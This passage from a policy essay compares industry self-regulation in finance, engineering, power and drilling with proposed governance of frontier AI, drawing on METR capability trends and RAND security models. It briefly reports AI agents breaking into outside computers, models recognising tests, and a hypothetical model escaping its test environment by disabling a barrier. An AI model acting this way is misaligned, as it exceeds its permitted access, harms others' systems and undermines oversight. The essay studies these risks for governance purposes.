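SEC approval protects the public from rules that are too weak, and it protects small firms from rules meant to exclude them. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC publishes it, takes comments and decides whether it is consistent with federal securities law. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, whereas FERC cannot rewrite the power grid's. Nobody outside the Authority would have to approve its standards, so a smaller AI company that believed a testing rule was designed to raise its costs would have no regulator to complain to.

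In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and for outages that left them unable to trade, among other failures. A voluntary body can write fines into its contract with members, but it would have to sue a member that refused to pay, and a member facing a very large fine might quit instead.

Expulsion is FINRA's most severe penalty, and a court ruling has made explicit that FINRA depends on the government to impose it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, and the judges thought it likely that a private body could not constitutionally do that without a government agency's review. If Congress ever made membership in the Authority compulsory, it would probably have to provide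 a federal supervisor as well.

A voluntary body that punishes outsiders faces a different legal risk, antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable because it had made its members cut a dealer's telephone connections without giving him a reason or a hearing. If the Authority told its members to stop supplying models to a developer that failed its audit, the developer could sue the three founders for an illegal boycott, because they compete with it.

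Adopting the five attributes would reduce this risk somewhat. Under a 2004 law, a standards body that notifies the government of its work has to pay only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case, instead of triple damages like those that threatened ASME. To qualify, the body must use procedures that provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it covers writing standards more clearly than it covers punishing people who ignore them.

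The Authority could gain some power without a statute. Insurers might refuse to cover developers that aren't members, much as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer was prepared to refuse utilities that left INPO. Large customers and government buyers could also make membership a condition of their contracts. These pressures would work best on companies that sell to cautious businesses, and would have almost no effect on a company that gives its model away.

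Even FINRA's full powers have not always been enough. In 2009 a committee of its board found that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud years before the fraud collapsed. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and receives a steady flow of complaints, so it can learn from many small frauds. Courts can return at least some of the money investors lose. But an authority for frontier AI would have only a few companies to learn from, and no court could undo a catastrophe.

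### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation give practical reasons for it. Trump told reporters that models are so complex that they are "very hard" for an outsider to examine, and he has promised never to "stifle" a technology in which he says the United States leads China. Vice President JD Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

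In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was more enthusiastic and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Events that week gave both sides some evidence. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although no federal law required it to. Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal safety concerns months before the company's agents broke into other organizations' computers. A company can evidently restrain itself, but OpenAI seems to have done so most visibly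 after its agents had caused a scandal.

Critics think the companies' incentives are the main problem. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts the public should put so much faith in self-policing, because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg have also criticized leaving safety to the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

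The race between companies is the strongest part of this argument. Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem in one company's new model, and fixing it would take three months. If rivals release comparable models in the meantime, the company loses customers, and perhaps the money to train its next model. The accord gives it no assurance that a rival with the same problem would wait too. A binding rule would provide that assurance, which may explain why the companies wanted federal oversight for their standards body.

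Lawsuits can also change the incentives. OpenAI already faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs argue that the company isn't excused just because the agents acted autonomously. A large judgment would give every developer a reason to contain its agents.

Politics also complicates government supervision. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI receives lenient treatment, but the task force answers to the president, whereas FINRA's supervisor is a commission designed to be independent. A statute could make an AI regulator more independent of both donors and the White House.

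### Proposals for binding federal rules

AI companies have been more willing to ask for federal rules than the oil companies were. On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. That week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards in a speech to the UN Security Council. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed her own framework.

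Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". In November he set out a much stronger system in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation under which:

- Frontier developers would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block a training run that it considered too risky.
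- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The power to block training would go further than the FDA's power over devices, which mostly applies when a manufacturer wants to sell one. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants to pace development because models increasingly help build their successors, so a flaw in one could spread to the next before anyone had examined it. A waiting period would give evaluators time to look for flaws.

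Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules of their own regulator to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and a three-month wait, while a new competitor might run out of money. The smaller labs' complaints about the private review framework suggest that the concern is reasonable. Legislators could reduce the risk by applying the rules only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend enormous sums on computing. Sacks's objection also applies to the accord, since the largest companies drafted it and will write the standards it requires.

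None of these proposals has become law. At the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. Speaker Johnson said that technical progress had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Congress had also considered overriding state AI laws but had not done so.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may give Cantwell and Trahan more influence over what comes to a vote. Any bill that has not passed by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. If it passes, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

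## What the cases share and where they differ

Six older fields and two efforts on AI gave these answers to the four questions:

| Case | Who writes the standards | How fast they change | Who enforces them, and how | Rare, severe hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | ASME, a society of engineers | New edition every two years, which states adopt later | States, through inspectors who can refuse a boiler | Little tested outside nuclear plants, where the NRC adds its own limits |
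| Medical devices | Private bodies such as ISO, with FDA staff on many committees | Seven and 12 years between editions of the main risk standard | The FDA, through premarket review, inspections and recalls | Manufacturers set their own limits, on scales that usually stop at one death |
| Buildings | The ICC and NFPA | New edition every three years, then five to ten more for most places to adopt it | Local governments, through permits and inspections | Good general safeguards, mostly written after a disaster and for new buildings |
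| Power grid | NERC, with industry ballots | 19 months to 27½ years from an event to a binding rule | NERC and FERC, through fines, since 2007 | A margin for any single failure, weaker when one cause disables several parts |
| Offshore drilling | API, which also lobbies | Almost ten years for the cementing standard | A federal regulator, but safety management was voluntary until 2010 | Failed at the Macondo well |
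| Cybersecurity | NIST, a federal agency | Four and six years between versions of its framework | Nobody for most companies; the TSA for pipelines since 2021 | New encryption was ready before any known quantum attack |
| Formal AI standards | ISO, INCITS, European standards bodies and the EU's experts | Most of a year for the EU's code; no date for INCITS | Auditors whom companies hire, some states, and the EU through fines | Developers mostly set their own limits |
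| White House accord and planned Standards Authority | AI companies, with White House help on the accord | About a week for the accord | Nobody so far | The accord covers training but sets no limit on what a model can do |

How well a standard worked tracked how it was enforced more closely than who wrote it. The man who proposed ASME's boiler code ran a boiler company, but the code still worked, partly because inspectors could reject a boiler. NIST has no members to please, but its cybersecurity framework gave nobody the power to make a careless company improve. Who writes a standard does affect how strict it is, as API's slowness in producing its cementing standard suggests. A weak provision does less harm when someone else can reject it, as the NRC does with parts of ASME's code.

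Eight cases are too few to prove this, and the older fields differ in much more than their rules.

### Ten doublings in one code cycle

The time that a committee takes matters more when its subject changes quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR in November that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. At that pace, the three-year cycle of the model building codes spans ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000:

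| Process | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's drafting and first vote on substation security | 77 days | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| One edition of ASME's boiler code | 2 years | 7 | 100 times |
| One edition of the model building codes | 3 years | 10 | 1,000 times |
| ASTM's first bunk bed standard | 4 years | 13 | 10,000 times |
| ISO's usual interval between reviews | 5 years | 17 | 100,000 times |

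To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks and times the ones who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

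Here *β* describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. Public models now reach an *h* of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete.

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real work. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than time horizons for software tasks.

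The factor of 1,000 also assumes that the recent pace will last for three years. In its January note, METR put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, which would give a factor of 35 to 64. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. A 10% change in the November estimate would still put the three-year factor between about 550 and 2,200.

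Increases in time horizon by the same multiple also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models went from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Today's leading models are well past that easier stretch, so part of their earlier growth may have looked more impressive than it was.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are a poor guide to work inside companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times Google's. A fixed gap of 33 times is about five doublings, which would give a committee about 18 more months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which matters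 more for standards than the gap does.

How dangerous a model is depends on which skills it has, who can use it, how well its safeguards work and whether it stays within its instructions, so danger does not rise in proportion to time horizon. A model that fails at most long tasks could still supply the one step that a would-be bioterrorist lacks. A developer might also make a model harmless by containing it well, even if the model can do weeks of programming.

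The estimate does show how quickly a test can become useless. METR tries to build tasks that models will manage only one or two years later. Even so, by May 2026 it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it needed harder tasks for the November estimate. A committee that had written METR's earlier tasks into a three-year code would now be testing the best models on tasks too easy to measure their abilities.

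Some rules stay useful much longer as technology changes. ASME's boiler formula worked at any pressure because pressure was one of its terms, and the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any one element still makes sense with new kinds of power plant. A rule about who may stop a model from being released could also last.

### What a clean safety record can prove

The rule from the infusion pump example, three divided by the number of trials, has a short derivation. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

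*e*^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A regulator would need about 30,000 accident-free system-years to show that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The 100,000 boilers in the United States in 1890 accumulated that much operating time every four months. The country's 104 nuclear reactors in 2010 would have needed 288 years. If each of the twelve developers with a published safety policy ran one frontier system, they would need 2,500 years. After one year without an accident, they could show only that the risk from each system was below about 22% a year.

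Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per system per year may be too high to accept. Twelve such systems would have a 3.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 30 years.

The same arithmetic applies to METR's measurements of ordinary failures. METR wrote in a January note that measuring a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, which matches the formula, since 3/300 is 1%. The tasks would also need an error rate far below 1%, or broken tasks would look like failures of the model. Showing a failure rate 100 times lower would require 100 times as many tasks and much more reliable grading.

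The formula also requires every trial to be an independent test of the same thing, and frontier AI violates that in two ways. First, developers replace their leading models within months, and each new model starts with no record. A developer that counts its old model's safe years as evidence about the new one assumes that the changes made no difference. The FDA makes a similar assumption when it clears a device as substantially equivalent to an older one, but a new pump differs much less from its predecessor than a new AI model does.

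The second problem is shared flaws. If 30,000 copies of one model run for a year without an accident, the year counts as 30,000 trials only for failures that occur independently in each copy, like a worn key on an infusion pump. But the copies have the same weights, so a new attack that works on one will probably work on all of them. For that kind of failure, the year counts as one trial, and the upper bound on the yearly risk is 95%. The record is worth somewhere between one and 30,000 trials, and nobody knows how many.

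Deliberate attackers, and models that can recognize a test, make a clean record weaker still.

Engineers in other fields divide an accident into steps and test each one instead of waiting for 30,000 years of data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could cause a disaster only by trying to leave its test environment, which happens once in 100 system-years, and then getting through a network barrier, which fails once in 100 attempts. The disaster rate would be 1 in 10,000 a year, but developers could check each of the two figures with about 300 clean trials.

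This works only if the barrier's failures have nothing to do with the model's attempts. Suppose that one attempt in ten comes from a model that has already found a way to switch the barrier off:

Rate = 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

A single shared cause has raised the rate to 11 in 10,000, making the system 11 times as dangerous. A barrier that held against last year's model may also fail against this year's, so the developer would have to repeat the 300 trials.

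Other safeguards, such as extra stairways and storm shelters, need no estimate of probability. Keeping a model off the internet during its riskiest training would limit the damage from many different failures, including some nobody had predicted. But this analysis can't measure the remaining risk, so someone still has to decide how many such safeguards are enough.

Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. The Gulf of Mexico had 79 losses of well control from 1996 to 2009, and then the Macondo disaster. If one in 80 such incidents becomes a disaster, a disaster would occur in the Gulf about every 14 years. A ratio based on one disaster is very uncertain, but the regulator could have seen from the incidents alone that the danger was not remote.

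### Five conditions behind the successes

Standards worked best where engineers understood how a product failed, near misses were visible, independent inspectors checked the work, the rules had legal force, and a public authority could act without waiting for a committee. All five conditions held for American boilers by 1919, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

The AI case is weakest on understanding failures. Boiler engineers could calculate the pressure at which a shell would burst, and Shor had proved which encryption a quantum computer could break. AI developers cannot calculate which change in training will produce a model that breaks into other computers. They understand misuse somewhat better, because the steps for making a known weapon do not change and testers can assess how much a model helps with each one.

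Near misses have become much easier to see. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems, and the EU now sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These reports are most useful for learning about break-ins, which leave traces on someone else's computer. A user who gets most of the way to a biological weapon with a model's help and then gives up may leave nothing to report.

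Independent inspection exists, but it depends on the developer's consent. METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

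That is a legitimate reason, and the TSA keeps pipeline companies' security plans secret for a similar one. But the TSA can order a company to act on what it finds. METR could have published a warning if it had reached an alarming conclusion, but it could not have stopped anything. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to that evidence alone would not have settled the matter.

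The cases differ in legal force. The EU can fine developers. California can penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework, however weak that framework is. The White House accord has no announced penalties.

The United States does not meet the last condition, because no federal body there can block a frontier model on its own authority. The European Commission can challenge a developer's decisions and impose fines. In older fields, the power to intervene helped mainly when officials used it. The CPSC overrode ASTM's bunk bed standard. The FDA did not use a similar power for feeding tubes and waited for an international design.

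The power grid shows why legal force is not enough without an authority that can write standards itself. FERC can fine companies and reject NERC's standards, but it can't write its own, and a binding rule on cold weather still took more than ten years.

Congress could pass a law that creates an inspectorate, gives standards legal force, sets up a regulator and requires companies to report near misses. But understanding how models fail will take research, and a law can't determine when that research will succeed.

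### Standards that came early or quickly

Standards committees can work quickly. Under much the same procedures, NERC took more than ten years to write a standard for cold weather but only 77 days to write one for substations, for which FERC had set a deadline. A binding timetable also helped NERC complete its proposed rules for data centers in 2026. After the Station nightclub fire, NFPA took less than six months to require more sprinklers, but sprinklers already existed and were known to work.

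The TSA issued its first pipeline directive even faster, though it had to rewrite the second a year later. When a hazard could recur at any time, issuing a flawed rule now and fixing it in a year may be better than having no rule for several years.

Agreements reached quickly usually had weaker requirements. The substation standard requires a security plan but not a wall, and the White House accord contains no test that a model must pass. A deadline could probably get AI companies to agree on procedures within months, but it would be much less likely to get them to agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

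Only NIST's post-quantum encryption standards arrived before the hazard had caused any known harm. Even in that case, NIST began its search 22 years after Shor's proof. AI developers could copy NIST's open contest by paying outsiders to attack their safeguards before release, but they have no equivalent proof of which methods will fail.

The grid's solar storm standard is also a partial exception, since it covers storms stronger than any that modern American utilities have experienced. But it came long after a weaker storm blacked out Quebec.

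### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

Given this record, should governments still leave AI mainly to private standards? Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, say yes. The two University of Pennsylvania legal scholars call private standards a "second-best" approach in a world where the best one is unattainable. They follow the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an ideal that nobody can build. They see four advantages over traditional regulation:

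- Experimentation: companies can try competing standards, and the market can choose between them, as it chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for home networks. A flawed government rule binds everyone until officials change it.
- Expertise: people who build AI systems know the most about them, and agencies struggle to compete with salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs.
- Speed: EU legislators had to rework their draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 relied on a threshold of computing power that critics considered out of date within months.
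- Reach: a standard can cross borders more easily than a law.

Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may ignore voluntary standards, that large firms may dominate the committees, and that a committee can act before anyone knows what works. They propose designing better standards bodies and keeping the government as a backstop. The threat of regulation would push companies to adopt stricter standards, and negligence law would punish carelessness.

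They also suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants. Currently, if civil society groups hold 15% of the seats, the other 85% can reach "consensus" over their objections, which the proposed rule would prevent.

The older cases support the argument about expertise, since the FDA and the NRC both rely on private committees for knowledge they would struggle to assemble alone. But the NRC has enough expertise to find weak provisions in ASME's code, so an agency can check a standard it could not easily have written.

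The record on speed is much less favorable. API spent almost ten years on its cementing standard, and CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines for the AI Act. The article is right that private bodies have more freedom to become fast, but few of the older ones did so without a government deadline.

Competition between standards bodies did not reliably improve safety either. The ICC gave home builders reserved seats when it faced a rival building code and needed their support. That agreement stayed out of the news for 17 years, although Mueller and Yoo expect public criticism to discourage companies from choosing a weaker venue.

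Mueller and Yoo's successful examples come mostly from the internet and wireless networks, where a product that doesn't follow the standard won't connect to anything. They recognize that other standards, such as those on bias, impose costs on a company without an immediate benefit to it. Standards that protect against catastrophe are also like this, because most of the benefit goes to people who are not the company's customers.

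They also argue that governments can't easily regulate AI by results, because there is no simple way to measure its risks. A private committee would have the same difficulty, since even skilled members can't set a reliable limit on a danger nobody can measure.

Offshore drilling provides a rough test of whether the threat of regulation influences companies. After the regulator finished considering a mandatory rule, the share of production from operators with a safety program fell from 98% in 1998 to about 60% in 2006. This fits the view that companies respond to a credible threat, but it also shows that the effect can fade when the threat does. President Trump was opposed to federal legislation on AI in September, so American developers faced only a weak threat of regulation.

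The article's main limitation, which Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, is that it mostly compares private standards with traditional regulation and leaves out the many possible combinations. The best results in older industries came from combinations, as when ASME wrote the boiler code and the states enforced it. A private "second-best" system may well be better than a government that tries to write every technical rule itself, but it is not necessarily better than private standards with a public inspector.

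### RAND's four models for AI security

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) consider some of these combinations in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the nonprofit research organization RAND. They studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. Their report covers only security, meaning protection against the theft, misuse or compromise of AI systems, which is one part of catastrophic AI risk.

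They found that successful systems combine capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these is weak, companies comply less and leave more gaps. Three of the four models they propose have all four elements in some form, and the last relies on voluntary cooperation:

| RAND's model | How it would work | Security achieved, in RAND's judgment | Closest past arrangement |
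|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new federal institute approves security plans, inspects developers and can suspend their operations | High | The TSA's pipeline rules, with the NRC's power to shut a plant |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government pass an outside audit | Medium | The Defense Department's certification of contractors |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium certifies members, lists them publicly and can withdraw certificates | Medium-low | INPO without the NRC behind it |
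| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence, expertise and testing with willing developers | Low | NIST's cybersecurity framework and CAISI's voluntary agreements |

Mitch and colleagues rank the models in the same order for how likely companies are to comply, and in roughly the reverse order for how little they burden industry. These ratings are judgments, but they are mostly consistent with the older cases. Pipeline companies could ignore the TSA's guidelines until the agency made its requirements binding. Peach Bottom, a badly run nuclear plant, kept operating despite INPO's warnings until the NRC ordered it to shut down.

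Procurement's middle rank may be slightly too high. The Defense Department put security requirements in its contracts years before it had a good way to check compliance. RAND's version avoids that mistake by requiring an outside assessor from the start, but it would still not cover developers that don't want federal customers. It might also lead to weaker requirements, since strict ones could drive developers away.

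The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI most closely resembles the industry-led model. RAND's version has features the founders have not announced, such as a public register and separate committees for standards, disputes and compliance. The White House accord falls between the industry-led model and self-regulation, because it requires outside auditors but has no common certificate for a company to lose.

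Mitch and colleagues say the choice of model depends on the risk. In their view, government-led enforcement may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, while a more moderate view of the danger could justify an industry-led program.

None of the four models closely matches the power grid, where a private body writes the rules and a federal agency approves them and helps enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight of their Standards Authority, which would have been closer to the grid's arrangement.
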